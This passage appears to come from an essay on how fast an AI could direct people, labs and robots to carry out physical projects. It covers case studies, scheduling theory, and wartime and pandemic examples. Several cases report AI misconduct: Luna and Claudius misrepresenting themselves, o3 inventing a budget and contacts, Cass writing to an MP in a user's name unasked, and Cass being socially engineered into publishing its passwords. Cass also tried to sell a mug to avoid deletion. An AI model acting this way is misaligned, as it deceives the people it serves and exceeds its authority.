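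The results look much better when the workers already have the skills. In December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard method for copying DNA (OpenAI, *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, 2025). GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variations at a time, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and GPT-5 used these to propose the next batch. The scientists could answer its questions but gave it no guidance.

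Five rounds of testing covered 44 variations of one part of the method, and a single round covered 13 variations of another part. The improved method yielded 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain came from the single round, which raised the yield by a factor of about 36, while the best result from the five rounds was a factor of 2.6.

Checking the results took extra laboratory work. The scientists measured each of the 44 variations once, then retested the eight best and found that many had looked better than they were. This was to be expected, because the highest of 44 single measurements is likely to be high partly by chance. An AI that acted on the first result would save a few days but might base its next experiments on an error.

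The factor of 79 is not a gain in speed. Each round took one or two days, as it would have with a human planner, and GPT-5 had to postpone variations that needed materials the laboratory didn't have. Suppose a round takes a day and a half, and a biologist would then need another half day to study the results and choose the next batch. Five rounds would take 10 days with the biologist and 7.5 with an AI that chose immediately, so the AI would be about 1.3 times as fast.

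GPT-5 might save more time by finding in five rounds what would take people fifty. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show whether it did, because OpenAI compared GPT-5's result with the standard method, not with the results of biologists who had the same number of attempts. OpenAI also has an interest in a good result. It doesn't expect the new chemical step to replace the simpler standard one for most purposes. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can direct useful laboratory work without a person choosing each step, as long as skilled people carry it out.

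### A fridge and a shop

Running a business is harder to direct in this way, because the work is not a set list of experiments. In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real situations, put one in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop, known as Project Vend, was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The AI, an instance of Claude nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with suppliers. Anthropic explains that Claudius emailed Andon Labs whenever it needed physical help, and employees came to restock the shop.

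The first phase lasted a month, according to VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* (2025). Claudius lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let Anthropic's employees talk it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic recounts these failures in its report on the second phase. They had little to do with Claudius's lack of a body. The second phase used newer models and gave Claudius an AI manager to approve its plans. The shop became profitable, though The Decoder notes that serious weaknesses in the AI's independence remained. Because the model and the organisation changed together, it is hard to tell which helped.

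In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Luna chooses the products, prices and suppliers, while the staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

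Luna had trouble with basic management. It ordered large quantities of things the shop didn't need. The day after the grand opening, it got the staff rota wrong and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in, according to Claw Times, which cites Business Insider. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. A rota mistake like this wastes an hour or two at worst in a shop, but on a building site it could leave a crane crew waiting for a day.

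Other delays came from outside. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, mentions suppliers who stopped replying and software tools that didn't work.

### Waiting for the manager

Two psychiatrists tried to buy mugs from Andon Market in June. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop didn't have permission to accept any payment. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the purchase then took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

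The customer, the worker and the mugs were all in the same room, so the physical part of this sale would have taken a minute. Luna could have avoided the whole delay by letting staff take cash when it was unavailable. Tomašev and colleagues count passing on authority as part of delegation, and this sale shows why. When a manager keeps every decision, everyone has to wait for it, and an AI that sometimes goes offline can cause long waits even if it thinks quickly.

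Luna was also slow to deal with one of its employees, who was repeatedly late for work. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna spent several months on the problem, giving escalating warnings and extra training, before it recommended dismissal. At first it tolerated the lateness, partly because its staff handbook was no longer in its working memory.

According to the commentator Goryachev, a member of Andon Labs' staff eventually had to tell Luna to search its own guidelines and reconsider whether the employee was suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and human colleagues reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

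*AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), another AI-written entry in the same OECD register, reports that the shop has made heavy losses. Many new shops lose money, so without a similar human-run shop for comparison, the losses are weak evidence about Luna. The mugs and the forgotten handbook are more informative, because in both cases the AI delayed people who were ready to act.

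### An event in a park

In May 2025, a group of AI agents in the AI Village set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The AI Village is a project in which several agents pursue a shared goal on their own computers while the public watches and sends them messages. After 33 days, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco to hear the story, according to the organisers' account in AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

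The agents wrote the story, made the slides and the sign-up form, and publicised the event online, but they struggled to find a venue. One agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a budget, and the agents sent only eight emails in total to possible venues. The organisers eventually told them to give up and choose a park. Then o3 invented a list of 93 email contacts, and the agents spent four days looking for it, although several people told them it had never existed. If one of these agents had given a worker a false instruction, the worker could have wasted those four days too.

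The agents had better luck with Larissa Schiavo, who saw their request for an event host the day before the event. Schiavo recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, replied to her offer within 15 minutes and told her where to be and when. When she hadn't answered after 17 minutes, the agents considered sending an urgent reminder. Then their working day ended. She sent three emails asking for the instructions, and the slides arrived almost 29 hours after the first email, 22 minutes before she was due in the park.

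The agents ran for about two hours a day, so a worker whose question came up at a random time would wait about 10 hours on average for an agent to come back. Five such questions, each depending on the previous answer, would add about two days to a project. This delay came from how people set up the experiment, since an AI that ran all day could answer the questions in seconds.

Schiavo made up for much of what was missing. Before the slides had arrived, she decided to go to the park, and she brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection because she knew the phone signal there was poor. She counted the audience's votes aloud so that the agents could follow them on the video stream. When one branch of the story led nowhere, she told the agents, and they corrected the slides while everyone waited. She did this without pay, out of curiosity and because she had given her word. While the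 agents were trying and failing to order pizza, some arrived from a running club that happened to have too much.

This makes the event an imperfect guide to what an AI can get from a hired worker. Someone paid $25 to read from slides could reasonably have stayed home when the slides hadn't arrived by that afternoon. As working for an AI becomes routine, people may give it less of this kind of help unless it pays them for it or earns their loyalty.

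### Money, but no workers

Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an agent called Cass. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave it an email account, social media accounts, a payment card and about two weeks. When asked to report a pothole in London, Cass found the right address and sent a complaint, then decided to write to Fry's member of parliament in her name too. When asked to buy 50 paperclips, it found a cheap offer but couldn't get past the checks websites use to keep out automated buyers. The attempt cost more than $100 in computing charges.

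Cass also designed a mug and opened an online shop without being told how. Fry's team said they would delete Cass unless it sold a mug by the next morning, so it wrote to a newspaper editor and a museum for help, but it sold nothing. On another occasion, Fry pretended to be an engineer and persuaded Cass to reveal its passwords, which Cass then published on a website.

Cass had money and could contact people, but this achieved little with the paperclips because nobody was standing by to help. A person could have bought them at a stationer's in a few minutes, so the job was worth delegating even at a generous fee. The passwords matter for delegation too, because an AI that believes whatever a stranger tells it would also believe a worker who falsely claimed to have finished a job, or a rival who posed as its principal and called the workers off.

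### Faster work and its price

Companies have used software to direct manual workers for years, on a far larger scale than any of these experiments. In ride-hailing and logistics, software assigns jobs, sets performance targets and enforces rules of conduct. Its wide use suggests that it is profitable, but the profit could come from replacing dispatchers or reducing idle time between jobs, without making anybody work faster. Reducing idle time lets workers complete more jobs in the same period, but customers are served sooner only if they would otherwise have waited for a free worker.

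Tomašev and colleagues conclude that present systems of this kind often harm workers' welfare and take too little account of it. They point to a growing body of research that links such systems to worse jobs, stress and health risks. These harms matter in themselves, and they can also slow the work, because tired or hurried people make mistakes and unhappy people leave.

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that software makes people work 10 percent faster, but the share of jobs that fail rises from 5 to 15 percent. The number of jobs done properly per hour changes by a factor of

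1.10 × 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.98

so the extra speed has achieved slightly less than nothing. Suppose instead that errors stay the same, but people leave after 6 months on average when they used to stay for 12, and each newcomer works at half speed for the first month. The gain then falls from 10 percent to about 5. If both happen, the company gets about 6 percent less done than before, even though everybody looks busier.

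An AI could coach workers, for example by noticing that someone is tired and suggesting a break, or by looking for a less tiring way to do the job. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that better workers would bring a large gain depends more on this sort of coaching than on speed targets, which can only make people hurry. Employers might not choose coaching, though, because targets are easy to set and any harm they do falls mostly on the worker.

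Close direction may also weaken the skills that an AI relies on in its workers. Tomašev and colleagues describe an old problem with automation. When machines do the routine work and people step in only when something goes wrong, the people get too little practice to be ready when they are needed. A worker who has followed instructions through an earpiece for a year may no longer notice that a shelf is bending. The researchers suggest giving people some tasks just to keep them in practice, which slows work a little now to prevent longer delays later.

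They also suggest that an AI should sometimes work through a qualified person or give a task to a whole team. A foreman on site can see what the camera misses, answer questions while the AI is offline and take cash from a customer. But the AI has to brief and pay the foreman, who works at human speed. That wouldn't make sense for a two-hour errand, but on a building site a foreman might save the AI more time than extra cameras would.

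## When more workers finish a job sooner

However well an AI directs the work, hiring a second crew shortens a project only if both crews can work at the same time and the work they share is holding up the rest of the project. Planners have had a method for checking this since the 1950s.

### The longest chain

Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, describe a method they developed for the chemical company DuPont. The planner breaks a project into jobs and asks which jobs come immediately before each one, which come immediately after, and which can go on at the same time. Waiting for a delivery or for funds counts as a job. Since a job can start only when everything immediately before it has finished,

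earliest start = the latest finishing time among the jobs immediately before it

The planner works through the diagram from the first job to the last and finds the shortest time the whole project can take. The *critical path* is the chain of jobs that takes that long. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the US government's auditors, tells agencies to confirm this path because it sets the earliest completion date.

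Suppose an AI is having a small workshop built to house one large machine. Builders need 10 days for the foundations and 15 for the walls and roof, so the building is ready on day 25. The AI orders the machine on the first day, but it takes 40 days to arrive and another 5 to connect, so the workshop opens on day 45. Doubling the number of builders would not change that date. Paying the supplier to deliver in 20 days would save 15 days, not 20, because the machine would then arrive before the building was ready, and more builders would help.

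Extra people also run out of room. Kelley and Walker mention a job that could use ten men but has working space for five, and pairs of jobs that must be done one after the other because one endangers the people doing the other. They call the shortest possible time for a job its *crash duration*, and the job usually costs more as its duration approaches that limit. An article on *Linear programming* in Project Management Quarterly points out that the whole project may still end up cheaper. For instance, finishing early saves rent and managers' salaries.

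An AI could save time by noticing within minutes that a delivery will be late, or by finding a design that doesn't need the late part. It would save little by calculating the critical path faster, because Kelley and Walker's method already ran on three models of computer, and planners had drawn up projects with as many as 1,600 jobs.

### Dividing the labour

Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, made the argument behind Amdahl's law to explain why many processors working together would disappoint their owners. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. Engineers might halve that share but probably couldn't cut it to a third, so extra processors could raise performance at most five to seven times. His paper contains no equations. Others later wrote down the formula, which also limits the gain from faster thinking. For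 extra workers it is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

S is how many times faster the job finishes, p is the share of the original time spent on work that workers can divide, and n is the number of workers. As n grows, S approaches 1/(1 − p). If workers can divide only half of a job, adding more of them cannot cut its duration by more than half.

The formula assumes that workers never get in each other's way. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and do only 1.8 times the work, because they would sometimes need to use the same part of the memory at once.

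In an invented example, a project takes a human manager and one worker 100 days: 40 of thinking, 30 of labour that several workers can share, and 30 of unavoidable waiting. The AI thinks 100 times faster than the manager, and a team of ten workers spends 5 days on coordination.

| Days | Thinking | Labour | Coordination | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, one worker | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 | **100** |
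| Manager, ten workers | 40 | 3 | 5 | 30 | **78** |
| AI, one worker | 0.4 | 30 | 0 | 30 | **60.4** |
| AI, ten workers | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 30 | **38.4** |
| AI, unlimited workers, no coordination | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 30 | **30.4** |

Even with unlimited workers who need no coordination, the AI finishes the job only 3.3 times as fast as the original manager. With ten workers each, the AI is about twice as fast as the manager.

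Ten workers save 22 days for either employer. That makes the manager's project 1.3 times faster but the AI's 1.6 times faster, because the AI has already removed most of the thinking time. Fast thinking and extra workers therefore each give a larger speedup when combined with the other. Amdahl similarly thought that computer designers would waste their effort on parallel processing unless they sped up the sequential part by nearly as much.

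### A hundred sheds

Two decades later, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories seemed to have beaten Amdahl's law. They ran three engineering simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the work was sequential, so by Amdahl's formula the simulations should have run between 110 and 200 times faster than on a single processor. The researchers reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

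Gustafson (1988) explains in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem. The Sandia team enlarged the simulations as it added processors, and the processors could share nearly all the added work. The speedup factor of about 1,000 compares the machine with a single processor doing the enlarged job alone.

The same thing happens with building crews. If one crew builds a shed in ten days, it needs 1,000 days to build a hundred. A hundred crews can build them all in ten days. The last customer in the queue then gets a shed 990 days sooner, but the first still waits ten days.

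Gustafson wanted computer scientists to measure speed by letting the problem grow with the number of processors, and he thought the usual use of Amdahl's formula had created a "mental block". His measure suits an AI that wants as much housing as possible, but Amdahl's formula is better for an AI that needs one particular building.

### Replacing waiting with extra tests

The AI can shorten the 30 days of waiting in the invented project if they consist of three ten-day tests and none depends on the result of another. It can then run the tests at the same time and wait 10 days. With ten workers, the project then takes 18.4 days. With unlimited workers and no coordination, it takes 10.4 days, which is 9.6 times as fast as under the original manager, compared with 3.3 times when the tests run one after another. Each test still takes ten days, but the AI pays for three sets of equipment and people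 to look after them.

The time saved grows with the number of tests. Twenty trials of 10 days each take 200 days one after another but only 10 side by side. The advantage is smaller if the AI needs just one success, because it could stop testing once it found one. If exactly one of 20 recipes works, trying them one at a time in random order takes 10.5 trials on average, or 105 days. Running all 20 at once saves 95 days on average but requires 9.5 more trials.

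Often the result of one trial determines which trial is worth doing next. Even then, an employer with enough money can sometimes finish sooner by paying for several trials at once. Suppose an AI wants to find the lowest of 1,000 oven settings at which a glue will hold. It knows that the top setting works and that any setting above a working one works too. It could test the middle setting, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. Or it could test several settings in each round and need fewer rounds.

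| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 20 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 10 |

The second row looks like the best tradeoff, since it saves 70 days with less than three times as many tests. Going from 20 days to 10 takes another 937 tests.

This works because the AI can list every possible test in advance, which it usually can't do in exploratory research. Even if each trial had only two possible results, each leading to a different next trial, preparing for every sequence of 20 would take more than a million trials.

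Parallel trials don't help when one trial has to produce what the next one needs, such as a generation of plants. Scaling up a factory process raises a similar problem. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks notes that engineers might test a laboratory method for removing salt from water in a pilot plant that makes 10,000 gallons a day before they build one that makes 2 million. Starting both plants at once would be quicker if the pilot went well, but otherwise the owners would have to rebuild a plant 200 times the size.

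### Brooks's law

Brooks had worked on OS/360, a huge IBM operating system, in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argues that doubling the number of workers halves the time a job takes only when the workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. At the other extreme, assigning more women to a pregnancy doesn't shorten it. Most large projects lie in between, because somebody has to train each newcomer and the finished parts have to fit together.

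If everybody must coordinate with everybody else, a team of *n* people has

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. That makes 45 pairs for ten people and 1,225 for fifty.

The number of pairs is a better measure of effort than of delay. Fifty people can hold 25 conversations at once, so the delay depends on the 49 colleagues each of them has to talk to. In the invented project, 5 days of coordination for ten workers come to about four and a half hours with each colleague. At the same rate, other team sizes give these results:

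| Workers | Days of labour | Days of talking | Whole project, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 60.4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.7 | 39.6 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 38.4 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 42.5 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 27.2 | 58.2 |

The project finishes soonest with seven workers. With fifty workers, each spends 27 days talking and less than one day working, and the project takes nearly as long as it would with one worker.

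Brooks's law says that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a job, but the work planned for the first month takes two. If the rest of the estimate was right, 9 person-months of work remain, and finishing in the remaining two months seems to require two more people. One of the original three spends a month training the newcomers. Only the other two make progress that month, which leaves 7 person-months of work for five people to do in the last month.

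By simple arithmetic, the team of five would finish after 4.4 months, whereas the original three would have needed 5. Still, Brooks concludes that the newcomers don't help, because the team must redivide the work into five parts, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. These losses would have to reach 3 person-months to cancel the gain. Brooks gives no measurement of them and admits to "oversimplifying outrageously".

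Figures he gives later in the book support the general point. On nine large software systems at IBM, programmers each wrote about 10,000 instructions a year when their work required very little interaction, and 1,500 when it required a lot. Some of this difference may be because the programs that needed more interaction were also harder to write, a doubt Brooks raises about similar figures from Bell Telephone Laboratories.

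All this evidence comes from software. Brooks (1995) says in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* that managing a software project is more like other management than most programmers expect. Bricklayers probably need less discussion than programmers, but people installing a laboratory's pipes and wiring may need just as much.

### An AI in the centre

If 50 people report to one coordinator instead of to each other, the number of links falls from 1,225 to 50. Companies have always done this, but a human coordinator who gives every worker an hour needs 50 hours, so the last worker waits more than a working week. An AI that can hold 50 conversations at once finishes in an hour.

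It could also take over the training. If an AI had taught the two newcomers in Brooks's example while the original three kept working, the team would have finished after 4.2 months instead of 4.4. If the newcomers had also learned in a week what would have taken a month, it would have finished after 3.9, just inside the deadline. (Neither figure includes the losses from dividing the work again.)

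An AI is also well suited to keeping everybody up to date, because it could tell each worker only about the changes that affect them. On the OS/360 project, each programmer had a copy of the project's workbook, which was five feet thick within six months. About 150 changed pages arrived every day, and filing them took a noticeable part of the working day.

Brooks at first rejected the idea that programmers work best when they don't see the details of each other's parts, and called it a recipe for disaster. In 1995 he wrote that he had been wrong. His change of mind is a reason for an AI to give workers only the information they need, as long as it specifies exactly how the parts fit together.

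But many links come from the work itself. A plumber and an electrician who need the same wall have to agree who goes first and where the pipe runs, whoever their boss is. Brooks calls the usual tree-shaped organisation chart a "barely passable approximation" of how people on a project need to communicate. An AI with a good view of the wall might decide for them, but if its camera shows only half the wall, they will sort it out faster by talking to each other. An AI also can't make room for ten people in a space for five, or let the plasterer start before the pipes are in.

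Brooks also reports cases where managers did better by giving up control. A Microsoft manager described teams of 30 to 40 people who set their own schedules and settled their own quarrels. The former head of IBM's software business said that quality, productivity and morale all improved when the company delegated power to small teams. These are managers' accounts of their own decisions, and Brooks found that team members were more cautious about how much control they had really received. Still, they give an AI a reason to let a crew settle small matters itself, even if the AI has time to decide everything.

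An AI might also lose time by replacing a slow crew halfway through a job. Brooks had seen about half a dozen projects move from one laboratory to another, and none of the moves succeeded. The new team in effect started again each time, even with good documents and some of the original people. An AI that had recorded every step would have better documents, but they wouldn't contain everything the old crew had learned.

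An AI avoids the part of Brooks's law that comes from a manager's limited attention and some of the part that comes from training, but it is still limited by how the pieces of the work depend on each other.

### Liberty ships

Governments have occasionally given one urgent project almost all the money and workers it could use, which is about the best an AI employer could hope for. During the Second World War, 18 American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, cargo ships of a single standard design. The table gives times, in days from the laying of the keel, for the first ship, the fastest, and an ordinary one from later in the war.

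| Ship | Keel laid | Days to launch | Days to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick Henry | April 1941 | 150 | 244 |
| Robert E. Peary | November 1942 | 4.6 | 7 |
| A. Frank Lever | October 1943 | 39 | 53 |

The seven days for the Robert E. Peary exclude a lot of work, because the yard had already welded much of the ship together in large sections before laying the keel. An AI that decided to build a ship from nothing would also have to count the time spent on those sections. The later ship took more than seven times as long, so the record is closer to a crash duration than to normal practice.

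The ordinary ship is better evidence. It took about a fifth as long to build as the first one, and its recorded cost was $1.29 million, compared with $1.61 million for the first. The two came from different yards, so the comparison is rough, but the yard doesn't seem to have built faster by spending more on each ship. The main spending came earlier, on shipyards, cranes that could lift large sections, and crews who got quicker by building the same design many times.

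Welding sections in advance also changed the critical path, because crews could build the bow and the stern at the same time in different places. The ship occupied the slipway only while they joined the pieces. But most of the wartime achievement was throughput. The yards completed almost two ships a day on average, and if a typical ship took 53 days, about a hundred were under construction at any time.

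### A hospital in ten days

In Wuhan, workers built the 1,000-bed Huoshenshan Hospital between 23 January and 2 February 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It began to open the next day. More than 7,000 people worked on it in shifts around the clock. If all of them worked every day, they put in about 70 days of labour per bed.

The work of building hospital wards is easy to divide because the rooms are nearly identical. Factories had made many of the rooms as ready-to-install units, so crews on site mostly had to place and connect them. The designers also had a model in the emergency hospital that Beijing built during the 2003 SARS outbreak.

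The city used a huge workforce to build Huoshenshan in ten days, but the hospital was temporary. It closed on 15 April, after about ten weeks, so comparing its construction time with the years a permanent hospital takes exaggerates the gain in speed.

Using an existing building was even faster. In nearby Huanggang, construction of a permanent hospital had begun in 2013, and the structure had been standing since 2016. It was due to open in May 2020, but the authorities turned it into a quarantine hospital and opened it on 28 January, six days before Huoshenshan. Like Huoshenshan, it had 1,000 beds. An AI that needs a building quickly should therefore look for an unfinished or empty one before it hires 7,000 people to build a new one.

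### A vaccine designed in two days

Design was not the bottleneck for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had finalized the vaccine's sequence.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing the first trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
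| Early trials in people | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial and review | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |
| **Total** | | **342** |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved 2 days out of 342. The design was quick partly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses, so more thinking before the pandemic might have saved more time than faster thinking during it.

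Recruiting people faster could have saved more time. The large trial had 30,000 volunteers, and a certain number of them had to catch the disease before anyone could judge the vaccine. A trial with more volunteers reaches that number sooner. But more volunteers couldn't shorten the 28 days between the two doses, or the two months of observation after the second dose that the US Food and Drug Administration wanted for at least half the volunteers.

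Moderna took almost three months to enrol 30,000 volunteers. If an AI had enrolled them all on the first day, the trial and the agency's review would have taken about 106 days instead of 144, provided that enough volunteers had caught the virus by then. The 106 days include the time between doses, two months of observation and the 18 days that the agency took to review the application.

Moderna couldn't sensibly have run the early and large trials at the same time from the start, because the early ones had to show which dose to use and whether it was safe enough to give to 30,000 people. But it could make the vaccine while still testing it. Before the large trial had produced any results, the US government promised up to $955 million for development and about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. If the vaccine had failed, much of that money would have been wasted.

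Governments and companies also backed other vaccines at the same time, and by June 2020 were investing tens of billions of dollars in dozens of candidates. Suppose each candidate takes a year and has an independent 20 percent chance of working. Trying them one after another would take five years on average to find one that works. Trying ten at once would give an 89 percent chance of at least one success after a year, but the backers would pay for eight failures on average.

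## Robots, automated laboratories and other AI agents as subcontractors

Testing ten vaccines at once takes about ten times as much laboratory work as testing one, but people don't have to do all of it. An AI can also give work to robots, to companies that run experiments or make goods to order, and to other AI agents. These shorten different parts of the total latency.

| Contractor | What it adds | Delays it can shorten | What it still needs |
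|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Hands or wheels | Recruiting, physical work | A prepared site and someone to repair it |
| Cloud laboratory | Instruments and trained staff | Recruiting, instructing, physical work | A method that its machines can carry out |
| Contract manufacturer | Production machines and trained staff | Recruiting, instructing, physical work | Time to set up for a new product |
| AI agent | Planning, negotiation and contacts | Recruiting | Somebody or something with hands |

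A *cloud laboratory* uses mostly automated instruments to run experiments that customers order remotely. A *contract manufacturer* makes goods to another company's design. Both have their own staff, so an AI that hires one doesn't have to find or train workers itself.

### Five million robots, few of them free

A robot can start within seconds and work all night, but only if someone has already installed it and programmed it for the job. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Companies installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China, and are forecast to install 806,000 in 2029. On average, manufacturers have 152 robots for every 10,000 employees (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

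An AI couldn't use many of these machines because they are already doing other work. To use a car plant's welding arm for something else, the AI would have to persuade the owner to stop the production line while someone changed the arm's tool and wrote a new program.

Mobile robots are easier to get. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher. Most US customers for transport robots now rent them, so an AI with a short project wouldn't have to buy one.

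Humanoid robots would suit an AI with varied jobs, since they can in principle work in places built for people. But companies sold only about 7,000 full-size ones worldwide for commercial and professional use in 2025. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that many went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data to improve AI models. If those 7,000 were spread evenly by population, San Francisco would have less than one. Bank of America expects 1.2 million by 2030, which would give the city about 120.

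Robots are most dependable at repetitive work in a prepared place, such as moving goods around a warehouse or cleaning floors. Humanoids often still need a person to operate them remotely, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) mentions two more impressive cases. The battery maker CATL has a robot that fits connectors on a production line with over 99 percent accuracy, and Figure AI said that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator. Both jobs repeat the same few movements, though, and independent tests would be better evidence than a company's account of its own robots. Even if a robot needed help only once in 200 hours, a warehouse with 100 of them would need a person to help every two hours on average.

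With a remotely operated robot on site, an AI could have a rare machine repaired by any expert in the world, not just those who live nearby. The robot would need good enough hands, the point on which Cotra and Lee disagreed, and someone would have to put it there before the machine broke.

### From an order to a result

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston to look for a cheaper way of making a protein without living cells. The method mixes an extract of broken-open bacteria with DNA that encodes the protein and a range of smaller ingredients. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can tell how much has formed by measuring light. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how an order ran:

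1. GPT-5 wrote a file that specified the contents of a plate, a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times and had room for comparison samples.
2. Software rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out, for example because an ingredient was missing.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the file into instructions for the instruments.
4. Staff prepared the liquids and loaded them, along with the empty plates.
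5. Robotic arms and a moving track carried each plate between instruments, which filled the wells.
6. The plate stayed at 30°C, usually for 20 hours, while the protein formed.
7. An instrument measured the glow, and software sent the results to GPT-5, which used them to design the next round.

The project asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed the software check. Those failures did little harm, since they were caught before anyone had handled a plate. Missing materials caused more trouble. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional ingredients between rounds, and staff had to find suppliers. Most of the enzymes it suggested weren't on sale. Ginkgo also paid an outside company, Genewiz, to produce the DNA in bulk, so the work also depended on Genewiz's schedule and deliveries.

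When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, which delayed the results and changed the experiment. From the fourth round, GPT-5 received the actual incubation times and could take them into account.

Queues get much worse as a laboratory approaches full use. If orders arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and an instrument is busy for a share *u* of the time, then

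average wait = average time per order × *u* / (1 − *u*)

If orders take an hour on average, customers wait an average of 1 hour when the instrument is busy half the time, 4 hours when it is busy 80 percent of the time, and 19 hours at 95 percent. Owners of expensive instruments want to keep them busy, which means longer waits for customers in a hurry. An AI can pay for priority, but this delays other customers.

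GPT-5 completed six rounds in six months. The last three took two months, or about 20 days each. The reaction took only about one of those 20 days if all the plates in a round incubated together, and some plates spent just 6 hours in a shaking incubator instead of 20. The rest of the time went on designing, preparing materials, queueing, retesting and running an average of 79 plates per round. An AI might therefore save more time by using a well-stocked laboratory with spare instruments than by thinking faster between rounds.

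The gain in throughput is much clearer. The project covered more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, and GPT-5 designed 480 of the plates. The first round had 146 plates, with about 56,000 wells. At ten seconds a well, one person with a simple pipette would need about 20 working days to add one ingredient to all of them.

### How much the staff contributed

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds to reach a recipe that made the protein for $422 a gram. That is 40 percent less than the $698 a gram for the best published recipe. But the staff improved the DNA and the bacterial extract at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

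The staff also wrote the instructions for the instruments, which put the same amounts of extract and DNA in every well of a standard plate. The winning recipe uses less of both than the earlier record, and based on the published prices, that reduction accounts for roughly five-sixths of the fall in cost per litre. The rest came from cheaper small ingredients. The new recipe also made 27 percent more protein per litre, and GPT-5's choice of ingredients probably explains a good part of that increase.

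People even carried out the tests behind the record $422 figure. They used small tubes, filled by hand, because the reaction gets more oxygen there. The same recipe made about a tenth as much protein per litre in the robots' 384-well plates. OpenAI acknowledges that the system needed people to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients.

Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one case it divided by a million instead of a thousand, so every well got only two of the ingredients it could choose, both sugars, and no protein formed. The software check missed the error, and the robots filled the plate as instructed. A technician might have asked why almost all the other ingredients were missing.

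Like GPT-5's earlier work with Red Queen Bio, this project lacks a comparison with biologists given the same robots and the same six months, which would be the best measure of speed. Those biologists could also have used software to vary the recipes. Smith and colleagues believe this scale and speed would have been impossible without an AI-driven laboratory, but the experiment didn't separate the AI's contribution from that of the automation.

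An AI can speed up the work only so much by running more tests at once. Materials cost more than staff in these laboratories, so removing people doesn't make a thousand parallel tests cheap. A recipe that works for one protein also may not work for the next. When the researchers tried one of their best recipes on 12 other proteins, they could detect only nine of them.

### An agent that hires an agent

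In the invented errand, planning and checking take the AI less than half a minute out of 65 minutes, so it gains almost nothing by paying another agent to do them. It gains far more from an agent that already has couriers on call or knows what papers a post office requires. This creates a chain of delegation, in which an AI hires an agent that hires a person.

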